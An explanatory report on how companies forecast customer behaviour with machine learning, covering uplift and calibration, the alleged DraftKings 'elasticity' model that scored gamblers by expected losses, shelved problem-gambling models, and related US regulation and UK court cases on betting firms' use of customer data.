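# AI systems that forecast user behaviour their operators profit from

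## How these forecasts work and where the operator's interest enters

Many companies forecast what each of their customers will do next. A bank estimates who will fail to repay a loan, and a telephone company estimates who will cancel. Betting firms, insurers, online shops and chatbot makers make similar forecasts. These companies use machine learning, in which statistical models find patterns in the records of past customers and apply them to current ones. The output is usually a number for each person, and the company decides what to do with it.

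The operator is the firm that runs the forecasting system, and the user is the person whose behaviour it forecasts. The operator gains or loses by what the user does. Unlike a weather service, which earns nothing from rain and cannot cause it, the operator earns money when the user stays, bets or buys, and it can act on its forecast before the outcome occurs.

### From past behaviour to an action

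These forecasts start from a record of users' past behaviour. Most operators turn it into a table with one row per user and date, and columns for counts, sums and the time since the last event of a given type. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used 291 columns, including credit bureau scores, to forecast loan default.

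For each past row, the operator also needs to know what happened next. This outcome is called the label, and somebody has to define it. At Nubank the label is 1 if the user is 65 days late on a payment six months after the date of the forecast, and 0 otherwise. Definitions vary more for churn, which means a customer leaving or ceasing to use a service. *Segment Discovery* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, counts a customer as lost after a month without a payment for the service. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) uses a month without any transaction at a bank. A customer can meet either definition without having decided to leave. Burakov's transaction data ended on 31 December 2022, so 99.1% of the rows for January 2023 were labelled "churn". Burakov excluded that month because a model could have predicted most of those labels correctly from the month alone.

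Training then adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible, and the operator tests it on rows it has not seen. Nubank trained on 203 million rows and tested on 2 million from a separate period. The finished model scores more than 100 million users every day, which takes about five hours on 60 high-end graphics processors. Finally, the operator sets a threshold and acts on users who score above it. Nubank uses the scores to decide whether to raise a user's credit limit.

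Until recently, each new forecast required a new table and a new model. Several banks now train one large model on whole customer histories and reuse it. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the one at Revolut, a British financial technology company. It was trained on 24 billion events (payments, trades, messages and movements within the app) from 26 million users, by filling in parts of the record that the engineers had hidden. The trained model condenses any user's history into a list of numbers, and a simple linear model, which takes a couple of minutes to fit, turns that list into a new forecast. Burakov fitted ten forecasts on one such set of numbers, after training the underlying model for about two hours on a single graphics processor. The biggest change is that each additional forecast takes less work. Accuracy does not always improve, and Burakov's condensed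 histories did slightly worse than a hand-built table at forecasting which bank products a client would take up.

### Propensity and uplift

A propensity score is the estimated probability that a user will do something, such as leave, default or buy. An uplift score is the estimated change in that probability, or in revenue, if the operator takes a given action. An operator can select quite different people depending on which score it uses.

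In an invented example, a betting firm can afford to send one free bet. Customer A will bet this week with probability 0.90 without the offer and 0.92 with it. For Customer B, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.55.

| Customer | Without offer | With offer | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A firm that ranks customers by propensity sends the offer to A, who would almost certainly have bet anyway, while a firm that ranks by uplift sends it to B. The offer produces 20 additional bettors per thousand customers like A, compared with 350 per thousand like B. Ranking by uplift is therefore much better for the firm, but it also targets people most of whom would not have bet without the offer.

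The uplift for users with characteristics x is τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where Y(1) is the outcome with the action and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same user, so the operator has to run an experiment. It acts on some users, leaves a randomly chosen holdout group alone, and compares similar users across the two groups. A propensity score needs only historical records, which is one reason so many firms still use it when they want to know uplift.

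Marketing textbooks sort customers by how a campaign affects them. *Uplift Regression* (2019) lists the "persuadables", who respond because of the campaign; the "sure", who respond anyway; the "lost", who never respond; and the "do not disturb" group, whom the campaign puts off. The last group can be large. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a mobile phone company that was losing 9% of its customers a year. When it sent a retention offer to every customer, the rate rose to 10%. When it used uplift scores to choose 30% of customers for the offer, the rate fell to 7.8%.

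Li and colleagues found something similar at a company that sent messages about its services to customers whose estimated probability of staying was below 0.391. In a randomised experiment, customers who scored above 0.6 hardly reacted to the message, and those with low scores tended to leave more often when they got it. A policy based on uplift needed to contact only 6.5% of customers and retained more customers than the old rule. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two standard ways of estimating it from the same data give relative gains of 2.35% and 0.65%. Both also imply that the old rule beat sending no messages, which is hard to reconcile with the harm the experiment seemed to show among low scorers.

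The largest of these tests, analysed in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), covered over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university sent reminders to students who had yet to renew their applications for federal financial aid, and in the first year this raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Sending a limited number of reminders to the students least likely to file, who seem to need them most, did very badly. Students with a middling likelihood of filing responded best, and by choosing well the university could have had about 75% of the benefit from half the reminders. Estimates of uplift were noisy, though, and the best policies combined them with the ordinary forecast of who would file.

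Propensity is sometimes a good guide to whom to target. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) points out that in much of marketing, even the likeliest buyers buy less than 10% of the time. With no customers certain to buy anyway, those most likely to buy may also be the easiest to sway. Ranking customers by propensity would then put them in nearly the right order for targeting.

### Calibration and the price of a mistake

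To weigh costs against a score, the operator needs to be able to treat the score as a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given 20% happen. Formally, P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s for every value s. This can be checked only over a group of forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to meteorology and reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster put the chance of rain between 40 and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on eight of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

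*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that calibration concerns averages. Users who all score 20% may include some whose real risk is 5% and others whose real risk is 60%. A model that gave every user the overall average would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A model can also rank users in exactly the right order while its probabilities are far off. Ranking is enough for an operator that wants to find the thousand users most likely to buy, but setting a threshold by costs requires calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes.

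The rule for that threshold goes back to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a betting firm has a harm model, a model that forecasts damage to the user as distinct from revenue, and the model gives a user probability p of developing a gambling problem. If the firm intervenes, say by capping deposits, it may have raised a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, it may have missed a real case, and the expected cost is p × cost of a miss. Intervening is cheaper when

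p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

which rearranges to p > p*, with

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The result depends on whether the calculation uses the operator's losses or the user's. In an invented example, the operator loses 400 in revenue from a false alarm and 100 in complaints and unpaid debts from a miss. The user loses 50 from a false alarm, mostly in annoyance, and 3,000 from a miss.

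| Whose costs count | False alarm | Miss | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| User's | 50 | 3,000 | 0.016 |
| Both added together | 450 | 3,100 | 0.127 |

If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand users a 0.30 probability of developing a problem, about 300 of them will develop one. An operator that counts its own losses leaves all thousand alone, while one that counts the users' losses, or everybody's, intervenes with all of them. Both use the same model, with the same accuracy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) presents this as a major advantage of calibration, because when the relative losses from missed problems and unnecessary interventions change, the operator knows how to adjust the threshold and doesn't have to change the model. It also means that testing the model's accuracy cannot show whose losses the operator had in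 mind.

The simple formula gives correct decisions a cost of zero, but a betting firm that rightly restricts a problem gambler still loses that gambler's stakes. If that loss is also 400, intervening always costs the firm 400 and doing nothing costs it at most 100, so no score is high enough to make it act. Costs can also differ between users, and each user then gets a separate threshold, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) observes. For a customer worth 2,000 in revenue instead of 400, the operator's threshold in the simple formula rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so the heaviest spenders would need the highest scores before the firm stepped in to help.

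### Five places where the operator's interest can enter

The operator decides which models to build, what they forecast, how to weight errors, where to set the threshold, and what action follows. Directional bias is a consistent lean toward the operator's interest in these choices or in the resulting errors. Statistical tests can detect some forms of it.

The operator's interest is easiest to overlook in the choice of which models to build, because a model that was never built leaves no errors to examine. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested Revolut's system on credit scoring, fraud, recurring payments, product recommendations, the chance that a user will yield a gross profit, and the chance that someone who has abandoned a credit application will open a message about it. They also used it to estimate uplift, to find the message that best brings such people back. Fraud and default hurt users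 as well as the bank, but the rest of the list follows the bank's revenue and operations. It includes no model of, for instance, whether people were wise to abandon their applications. The work of building a model used to be a fair excuse for such gaps, but it is a weaker one when a new forecast takes minutes to fit. Labels remain a real obstacle, because the bank's ledger records missed payments but not gambling addictions or families cutting back on food.

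The model forecasts whichever outcome its label defines. A lender can predict late payment or hardship. A borrower who runs down their savings to pay on time counts as a success if the label is late payment, but perhaps as a failure if it is hardship. A betting firm can predict harm to a customer or, as DraftKings has done, how much the customer will lose.

How errors are weighted determines which of several models ranks best. *e-Profits* (Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging churn models by the profit they would bring instead of by accuracy. The operator makes an offer to each customer the model flags as about to leave. If the customer was leaving, the measure credits the operator with that customer's lifetime value minus the costs of the offer and of contact. If not, it deducts those costs. Customers the model does not flag count as zero, even if they then leave.

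The worked example has five customers. Customer A brings in 100 a month at a margin of 30% and has a retention probability of 0.80, so the lifetime value is 100 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.80) = 150. The offer costs 15 and the contact 5, which leaves a profit of 130. Customer E also yields 130. Customer B was never going to leave, so the offer is wasted, at a loss of 31.20. The model did not flag customers C and D, so they add nothing to the total, although C does leave. The total profit is 228.80.

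On a public dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, the new measure changed the models' ranking. When every model was tuned conventionally, the most accurate one yielded 19,292 from the most profitable fifth of customers, while a less accurate one yielded 38,184. Across all customers the two were close, and which one yielded more depended on how the researchers estimated retention.

This measure can seriously overstate the operator's profit because it credits the full lifetime value of every correctly flagged customer, as if the offer always worked. The uplift experiments show that this assumption can be far from true. In an article from the Rotterdam School of Management, Aurélie Lemmens argues for targeting by "profit lift", the additional profit that the intervention itself brings, which avoids the problem. Neither measure accounts for the user's interests. Both count it as a gain when a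 well-timed offer keeps a customer who would have found a cheaper contract elsewhere. That is acceptable in a marketing metric, but a firm that chooses its models this way has decided, before anyone discusses a threshold, to count only the errors that reduce its own profit.

The threshold often looks like a technical setting. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used free software library for machine learning, shows how to search automatically for the cut-off that minimises a "business cost" supplied by the programmer. The software can minimise any cost the programmer specifies, including the cost to the user. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) takes roughly this approach. It proposes asking both the decision maker and the people it decides about what they value, scoring each candidate rule on the decision maker's utility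 and on fairness to those people, and comparing the two scores.

The operator then acts on the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two uses of a risk score. A hospital that expects a patient to be readmitted can arrange follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the extra expense may cause the default. Both forecasts may be equally good when they are made. Steering means acting on a forecast to change the forecast behaviour in a direction the operator chooses, and it can serve the user or work against them.

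### The case for such forecasts

The interests of operator and user largely coincide in some uses, most clearly in fraud detection. The bank and its customer both lose when a thief empties an account, and both lose, though less, when the bank blocks an honest payment. The largest version of Revolut's new system raised the share of fraud caught by 65% over the previous model, and the share of alarms that were correct by 17%. Both improvements benefit the bank and its customers, though these are relative gains and Revolut keeps the absolute figures secret.

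Credit is a more mixed case. A loan that the borrower cannot repay hurts both borrower and lender, and a lender that can distinguish risks more finely can approve people whom a cruder rule would have rejected. Nubank's stated aim for its model was to reduce long-term defaults, and it judges the system by whether fewer users fall behind on payments. Braithwaite and colleagues report a 32% improvement in the bank's proxy for long-term results. How much borrowers benefited depends on the limits and prices the bank then offered them. Their interests also differ from the bank's in some cases, since a borrower who pays late, with fees, can be profitable.

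The strongest argument for these forecasts may be that they allow early help, which often cannot happen without them. By the time a patient is back in hospital or a student has lost a grant, it is too late for the cheap remedy. Even a well-meaning operator still has to decide whom to help. In the New York experiment, reminders had the least effect on the students who were least likely to file, so a university that ranked students by uplift alone would write to them last. Athey and colleagues suggest that such students may need a different message.

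## DraftKings: scoring gamblers by expected losses

DraftKings, a Boston company that runs sports betting and online casino apps, built an uplift system whose outcome was how much money the customer would lose. The New York Times described the system on 19 September 2026. *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026) says the newspaper interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, presentations, Slack messages and betting records from experiments on customers. DraftKings disputes the former employees' conclusions, though in public it has defended the targeting more than it has denied that the model existed.

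The model was for DraftKings' online casino. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the Times at length, reports that games such as blackjack and digital slots bring in a third of the company's revenue, although DraftKings offers them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

### The elasticity score

DraftKings began building the casino model in mid-2023 and similar models for sports betting at about the same time. Its data scientists trained the casino model on past records to predict how promotions would affect each customer's wins or losses. According to Levine, the model used dozens of inputs per customer, including how often the customer played, the daily account balance and the usual loss relative to the amount wagered. Another input was a separate churn model's estimate of how likely the customer was to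 stop gambling.

Each week the model turned a customer's recent activity into a score that staff called "elasticity". Customers with below-average scores counted as "inelastic", and DraftKings marked them for fewer incentives. The other, "elastic" customers allegedly received additional emails, texts, notifications and offers. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst whose job was to test the model on real customers, told the Times that the test was whether a customer would bring DraftKings more money than the promotions cost. If so, Butts said, the company would "open the floodgates".

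In economics, elasticity measures how strongly purchases respond to a change in price. A bonus works like a discount on gambling, and an inelastic customer is one whose gambling hardly changes when the discount arrives. DraftKings measured the response in money lost. Tupikova (2026), in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model*, describes the model as ranking casino players by how much they would lose per promotion. This makes it an uplift score, with the customer's loss L as the outcome:

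E[L(1) − L(0) | X = x],

and the promotion pays for itself when this exceeds its cost.

In an invented example, a casino keeps 5% of every stake on average and is considering a bonus that costs it $20.

| Player | Staked without bonus | Staked with bonus | Expected loss without | Expected loss with | Extra loss | Casino's gain after the $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, regular | $2,000 | $2,100 | $100 | $105 | $5 | −$15 |
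| Occasional | $200 | $1,400 | $10 | $70 | $60 | $40 |
| Has just stopped | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $30 |

The heavy player loses the most but gets no bonus, because it would barely change that player's behaviour. The casino gains more by sending the bonus to the occasional player. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* says a lawsuit accuses the company of finding gamblers "who tend to lose", but an elasticity score is meant to find people who would lose more if prompted. The two groups overlap in a casino because the odds favour the house in every game, so anyone who bets more can expect to lose more.

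DraftKings would want a churn model among the inputs because someone who is about to quit will lose almost nothing if left alone, so nearly everything that person loses after an offer counts as uplift. It is hard to tell from betting records whether a customer is moving to a rival app or trying to give up gambling. Both could get a high score, and an offer that brings either back counts as a success by the model's measure.

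The score's accuracy as a measure of uplift depends on the data behind it. If DraftKings had usually sent its best bonuses to its heaviest players, its records would show large bonuses alongside large losses even where the bonuses had changed nothing. A model trained only on those records would score the heavy players too high. The remedy is an experiment with a randomly chosen holdout group, as described earlier. The experiments that the Times reviewed suggest that DraftKings was at least testing how its offers affected customers.

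### The models of harm

Two other former employees told the Times that they had worried about what this kind of targeting would do to problem gamblers. When they raised the concern inside the company, they were told not to put any protections in place.

Meanwhile, another group at DraftKings was working on a model that used customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, said they had concluded that "even with simple rules" they could predict which customers would later need an intervention better than by guessing. In early 2025 the team prepared to present the model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer. By the day of the presentation, the meeting had been cancelled. According to two former employees, DraftKings also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

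Kalani told the Times that DraftKings' leaders had made a "collective decision" against using predictive technology for problem gambling. "We evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based," she said, and she called the company's existing system a "better methodology". A ProPublica reporter's experience casts some doubt on that last claim. The reporter deliberately bet like a problem gambler for a week, and DraftKings then invited the reporter to become a VIP (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026, *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*).

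A model of gambling harm would have needed much the same data as the elasticity score. For that score, DraftKings already had a table of how often customers played, what happened to their balances and how much they lost, all obvious places to look for signs of trouble. A harm model would also have shown how many of the "elastic" customers were at risk. Without one, neither DraftKings nor its critics could easily tell whether its promotions were going disproportionately to people with a gambling problem.

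### What DraftKings says in its defence

Kalani first answers that the tools are no different from those that other companies use to bring people to their products. This is right about the technique. Telephone companies and banks also rank customers by uplift, and a firm has good reason not to spend bonuses on people who will take the money without changing their behaviour. In sports betting, such a model also stops the firm from subsidising the few skilled customers who win over the long run. The comparison is weaker on the outcome, because a customer persuaded by an online shop to buy another pair of shoes gets the shoes, whereas the casino's uplift consists entirely of the customer's losses.

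DraftKings can reply to this too, by saying that customers get entertainment for their money. Kalani spoke of "customers who are betting within their means" and betting for fun. The argument is reasonable for such customers, and a $60 loss on an evening's blackjack may be no worse than a $60 concert ticket. But the elasticity score, as described, did not check whether customers were betting within their means, and only the company's harm models might have done so.

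DraftKings also denies targeting customers based on losses or indicators of problem gambling, according to Conneller (2026), in *DraftKings Accused of Using AI to Target Losing Gamblers in Class Action*. The denial about problem gambling could well be true, because a company that has shelved its models of problem gambling has no problem-gambling score to target with. Problem gamblers can still receive the offers, though, because a model can select them by their response to bonuses without anyone having labelled them.

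The first half is harder to reconcile with the former employees' accounts. It might mean that DraftKings does not choose people because of what they have already lost, and the invented example shows how a firm could pass over the customer who had lost the most. But the score that Butts and others described forecast future losses, and its inputs reportedly included past losses relative to wagers. DraftKings repeated the denial in November in answers to three Democratic members of Congress, who had asked about its VIP programme and its use of AI. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company told them it does not target likely losers but withheld figures on losses and revenue. Such figures could help settle the question, for example by showing how much bonus money went to customers at each level of loss.

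### Can account data predict problem gambling?

Kalani's claim that prediction "wasn't evidence-based" is the easiest to test, because researchers have studied it for more than a decade. In several studies, they asked online gamblers to fill in the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey on topics such as chasing losses and borrowing money to gamble. They then tested whether a model could identify the people with high scores from their account records alone.

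Luquiens, Tanguy and colleagues did this with a French poker site in *Tracking online poker problem gamblers with player account-based gambling data only* (2016). They invited all of the site's active players to take the survey, and 14,261 did. About 18% scored 5 or more, which the researchers counted as problem gambling. Their simple model used items such as whether a player had played more than 60 sessions or lost more than 45 euros in the last 30 days. It identified 80% of the problem gamblers and correctly cleared 50% of the others. For a thousand players like those surveyed, these rates give the following result.

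| | Problem gamblers | Other players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 410 | 554 |
| Not flagged | 36 | 410 | 446 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Only 26% of the flagged players have a gambling problem, so a firm that closed every flagged account would be wrong about three times in four. The model also flags half of the players without one. Still, flagged players are about three times as likely to have a problem as the rest, of whom 8% do. Simple rules therefore do better than guessing, much as Shannin said.

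Later work, such as *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (2023), has done better. Murch, Kairouz and colleagues studied 9,145 users of the province's public gambling site, who took the survey and released a year of their account data. They derived 144 variables from the data and compared six types of model. The best had an area under the curve of 0.84 for a PGSI score of 5 or more, which means it ranks a randomly chosen at-risk gambler above a randomly chosen other user 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the more severe cases, with a score of 8 or more, the figure was 0.83. The most informative variables included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they returned to the site. Murch and colleagues caution that a firm still has to balance catching at-risk gamblers against raising false alarms.

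Auer and Griffiths found similar signs in an online casino, a setting closer to DraftKings. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling with account-based player data in an online casino setting* (2023), they matched the survey answers of 1,287 players at a European casino to their account records. Problem gamblers lost more per session and per day, made more deposits within a session and more often emptied their accounts. Daily balances, which DraftKings reportedly fed into its elasticity model, would show some of these signs.

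A cautious company could fairly point to limits in all three studies. People who answer a survey about their gambling may differ from those who ignore it, and some who answer will understate their problems. The models also identify people who already have a problem, which is easier than predicting who will develop one. The results also depend on how common problem gambling is among the firm's customers. If the rate were 5% instead of 18%, only 8% of the players flagged by the French model would be problem gamblers.

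Many companies and researchers have used self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the operator to bar them from gambling for a time, as a more convenient label because the operator already has the records and needs no survey. For example, Percy, França and colleagues tested four kinds of model on 845 online gamblers in *Predicting online gambling self-exclusion* (2016) to see which best identified those who had excluded themselves. But self-exclusion is an imperfect measure of problem gambling, because many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and some people do so as a precaution or because they are annoyed with the site.

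In *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (2021), Catania and Griffiths examined 7,732 customers of the betting firm Unibet who had excluded themselves. Nearly a fifth had done so within 24 hours of registering, and about half had been active on fewer than seven days. Such records contain little gambling for a model to learn from, and the researchers concluded that self-exclusion is a poor stand-in for problem gambling. A model trained to predict self-exclusion may accurately forecast who will ask to leave but miss the people who keep playing and cannot stop. Shannin's team forecast the need for an intervention. If the team took its labels from DraftKings' past interventions, its model would have had a related weakness, because customers the company had overlooked would count as healthy.

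The published evidence is against Kalani if she meant that account data cannot predict problem gambling. She may have meant that nobody has shown that acting on such predictions helps people, which is a better argument. None of these studies measured whether flagged players gambled less after the operator contacted them, and a clumsy warning might send some of them to a less scrupulous competitor. But DraftKings was unusually well placed to find out. It was already running experiments on customers to see whether promotions worked, and it could have chosen half of the flagged customers at random, contacted them or capped their deposits, and compared their gambling with that of the other half.

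The accuracy the model needs also depends on what the company does with it. Closing an account on a 26% chance of a problem would be hard to defend, but leaving the customer out of the next round of bonuses is a much smaller step, and a healthy gambler loses very little if the model is wrong. With the invented figures used earlier for a deposit cap, the threshold was 0.127 when the calculation counted both the operator's losses and the user's. In the French study, 26% of flagged players and 8% of the others had a problem, so even that crude model would have been useful at this threshold. It would have been worthless at the operator's own threshold of 0.80, which neither group reaches. A firm that thinks mainly about its own losses can therefore sincerely conclude that a moderately good model isn't good enough.

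### FanDuel

The day after the Times published its investigation, CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* reported on FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival. A former FanDuel employee said the company used customer data to target people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. This resembles DraftKings' use of a churn model and raises the same problem, since a break may be a customer's own attempt to regain control. The former employee also said that FanDuel did not cut off problem gamblers, and that colleagues admitted they knew what they should do but said "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

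The evidence here is thinner than in the DraftKings case because it rests largely on one person's account and includes no description of a model or its inputs. Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, responded that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel lets customers limit their own bets and deposits. These tools help people who recognise that they have a problem and want to act on it, but they do less for others, whom a model that predicts harm might identify.

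CBS also featured a Virginia customer who said he bet up to $120,000 a year on a salary of $97,000. FanDuel then suspended him, according to *FanDuel Suspends a Customer After He Told CBS He Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). The company had records of his bets before he appeared on television, but it may not have had his salary. This is a limitation of account data, because the same stakes can be trivial for one customer and ruinous for another.

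A month earlier, members of Congress had questioned FanDuel about its VIP programme and responsible gambling. In a letter to Senator Richard Blumenthal and two members of the House, FanDuel (2026) promised to be "a transparent and cooperative partner" in protecting customers. The five-page reply left some of the lawmakers' eight questions unanswered, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Answers Some Of The Questions Posed By Congress*.

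### The lawsuit and the regulators

On 30 September 2026 Daniel Vest, a DraftKings customer from West Virginia, filed a proposed class action against the company in federal court in Massachusetts. Most of what *Vest v. DraftKings* alleges about the model comes from the Times. Vest adds his own experience, including about 70 or more messages from DraftKings in about 30 days and offers that arrived after a few days without a bet. The suit seeks the return of money that customers paid after DraftKings targeted them, damages, and an end to the practice. DraftKings denies the allegations. When Levine described the case on 5 October, no court had ruled on them or certified a class.

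DraftKings' privacy notices tell customers that the company "may use" their information "to assess whether you are responsibly playing", and that it may contact them with resources if it sees signs of a problem. Vest's legal theory is that this promise was part of the bargain when customers handed over their data, and that DraftKings used the data for the opposite purpose. The word "may" could weaken this argument, since DraftKings can say that it reserved the right to run such checks but never promised to.

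Vest has a reason to argue from a promise instead of a general duty of care. In March 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed DraftKings from another class action, in which customers said that its marketing and VIP schemes had caused their addiction. The judge found that state law does not require sportsbooks to police their customers' habits (Edelstein, 2026). Under such a rule, a betting firm takes little legal risk by not knowing who is in trouble, while a harm model could create a record that the firm knew and did nothing. This may be partly why such models are unattractive to operators, though nobody at DraftKings has said so. British courts have also considered what duties a betting firm has because of the data it holds.

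If the case goes forward, the experiments on customers could become important evidence. Vest was already a regular gambler and would have lost some of the money to DraftKings without any targeting. The uplift is the amount that the promotions caused customers to lose, and DraftKings may be the only party with the data to estimate it.

Regulators in Massachusetts moved faster than the courts. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* that by 25 September the state's Gaming Commission had told its staff to question DraftKings about the Times report and to survey how every licensed operator uses AI. The review was still under way in early October. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that regulators in Maine were also watching the matter. Surveying all operators could reveal more than an inquiry into one firm, provided the commission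 asks which harm models the companies considered and dropped as well as which models they run.

New York had begun drafting rules before the scandal. On 30 March 2026 its Gaming Commission released detailed drafts for public comment, which the local radio station WNBF traces to proposals by Governor Kathy Hochul. According to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*, the drafts would bar sportsbooks, casinos and horse-betting operators from using AI to send personalised promotions or suggested bets. This would rule out the elasticity model as the Times described it. But the ban's effect would depend heavily on what counts as AI, because an operator could achieve some of the same effect with a few fixed rules, such as sending a bonus to anyone who responded to the last one and then lost.

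The drafts would also require operators to look for customers at risk. Certain warning signs would trigger a review, which could lead to a three-stage intervention. The operator would first send the customer information about its responsible gambling features, then require them to watch a video tutorial, and finally suspend the account until they had spoken to its responsible gambling lead. It could close the account if the signs continued.

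Two of the triggers are deposits of more than $10,000 in 24 hours or $100,000 in 90 days. *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably*, a critical article on the site gamblingharm.org, objects that operators would have leeway over whether to intervene at all, though they might have to keep records for seven years of why they judged a customer not to be at risk. The deposit limits are also very high. The Virginia bettor staked $120,000 a year, or about $30,000 in 90 days, so he would have stayed far below the 90-day limit even if every dollar was a new deposit. Fixed limits are easy for a regulator to check, but these would mostly find very heavy depositors, while the poker players in the French study were showing signs of trouble at losses of 45 euros a month.

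## Two British court cases on what a betting firm's data oblige it to do

In 2026 British courts ruled in two cases on what a betting firm must do with the records it keeps of a customer's gambling. One was about whether a customer had consented to marketing based on those records, and the other about whether the firm should have seen that a customer was in danger and stepped in. The rulings mostly favoured the firms, and they help explain why a firm might prefer not to have a harm model like the ones DraftKings shelved.

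### RTM and Sky Betting and Gaming

RTM, whose name the courts have kept secret, is a former problem gambler who lost more than £45,000. He used Sky Betting and Gaming, the trading name of two companies, Bonne Terre and Hestview. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account. The firm then placed cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor) on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026), which omits the later appeal, reports 1,389 marketing emails.

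According to another law firm, Shoosmiths, RTM argued that the company had profiled him unlawfully and that its marketing fed his compulsion and increased his losses. The company's safeguarding systems failed to identify him, while its marketing systems kept sending him messages.

Bonne Terre relied on RTM's consent. UK data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to show that it obtained it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already reprimanded the company in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully.

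In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice held in the High Court that RTM's consent was not legally operative. She considered his actual state of mind, how freely he had chosen, and whether the company had evidence that he had agreed. The company could show that he had clicked, but in her view his addiction had left him with too little control over the decision for it to count as consent.

Under this test a firm could not defend itself by saying it did not know the customer was addicted, because the test depended on the customer's state of mind. Betting firms would have had a strong reason to look for addicted customers before sending them anything. But a firm sees only that a customer clicked, not why, and no published harm model is accurate enough to reliably tell addicted customers from others. Even a careful firm would therefore sometimes have broken the law with no way of finding out.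 Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026) says the ruling left businesses with an "ineradicable" risk of claims that they might have had no reasonable way to defend.

### The appeal

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal mainly considered what a firm must prove to show that a user consented to cookies, to the processing of personal data and to direct marketing. On 21 April 2026, three judges held that the test is objective and overturned the High Court's decision. A court should look at what the user did and what passed between user and firm, according to CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*. It does not have to assess the user's state of mind or autonomy. Lopez (2026), in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, notes that no appeal court had previously ruled on what consent means under the UK's data protection rules. The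 High Court's approach also had a procedural difficulty, because neither side had argued for the test the judge applied.

A firm can still lose under an objective test. A court can ask what the banner told users about profiling, how easily they could refuse, and whether somebody who clicks "accept and close" has agreed to personalised betting offers or has only closed the banner. But the answers are the same for every customer who saw the same page and did the same thing, whether or not they were addicted.

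The court did not adopt a general exception for cases where the firm should have noticed the addiction. Bateman (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre*, explains that even "constructive knowledge" of a user's vulnerability, meaning what the firm ought to have known, is not enough by itself to undo consent. Having a harm model therefore makes little difference to whether a betting firm's marketing consents hold. The position is less clear for a firm that actually knows a customer is addicted and keeps sending offers.

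The Court of Appeal sent issues back to the High Court for a different judge to decide, a result Slaughter and May call "a score draw". RTM has also appealed to the Supreme Court. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues: whether consent has any subjective element, when the Court of Appeal may decide a point without hearing a party on it, and when it may send a case back to a new judge. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that some of the appeal judges' side remarks may have made a different argument against firms possible.

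### Luke Ashton and Betfair

Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, took his own life in April 2021. His widow and family sued TSE Malta, which trades as Betfair and belongs to Flutter. At the trial in June 2026 the family accused Betfair of targeting an addict and worsening his addiction, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Flutter's Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case*. They said Betfair failed to identify and respond to his problem, and that this contributed to his death.

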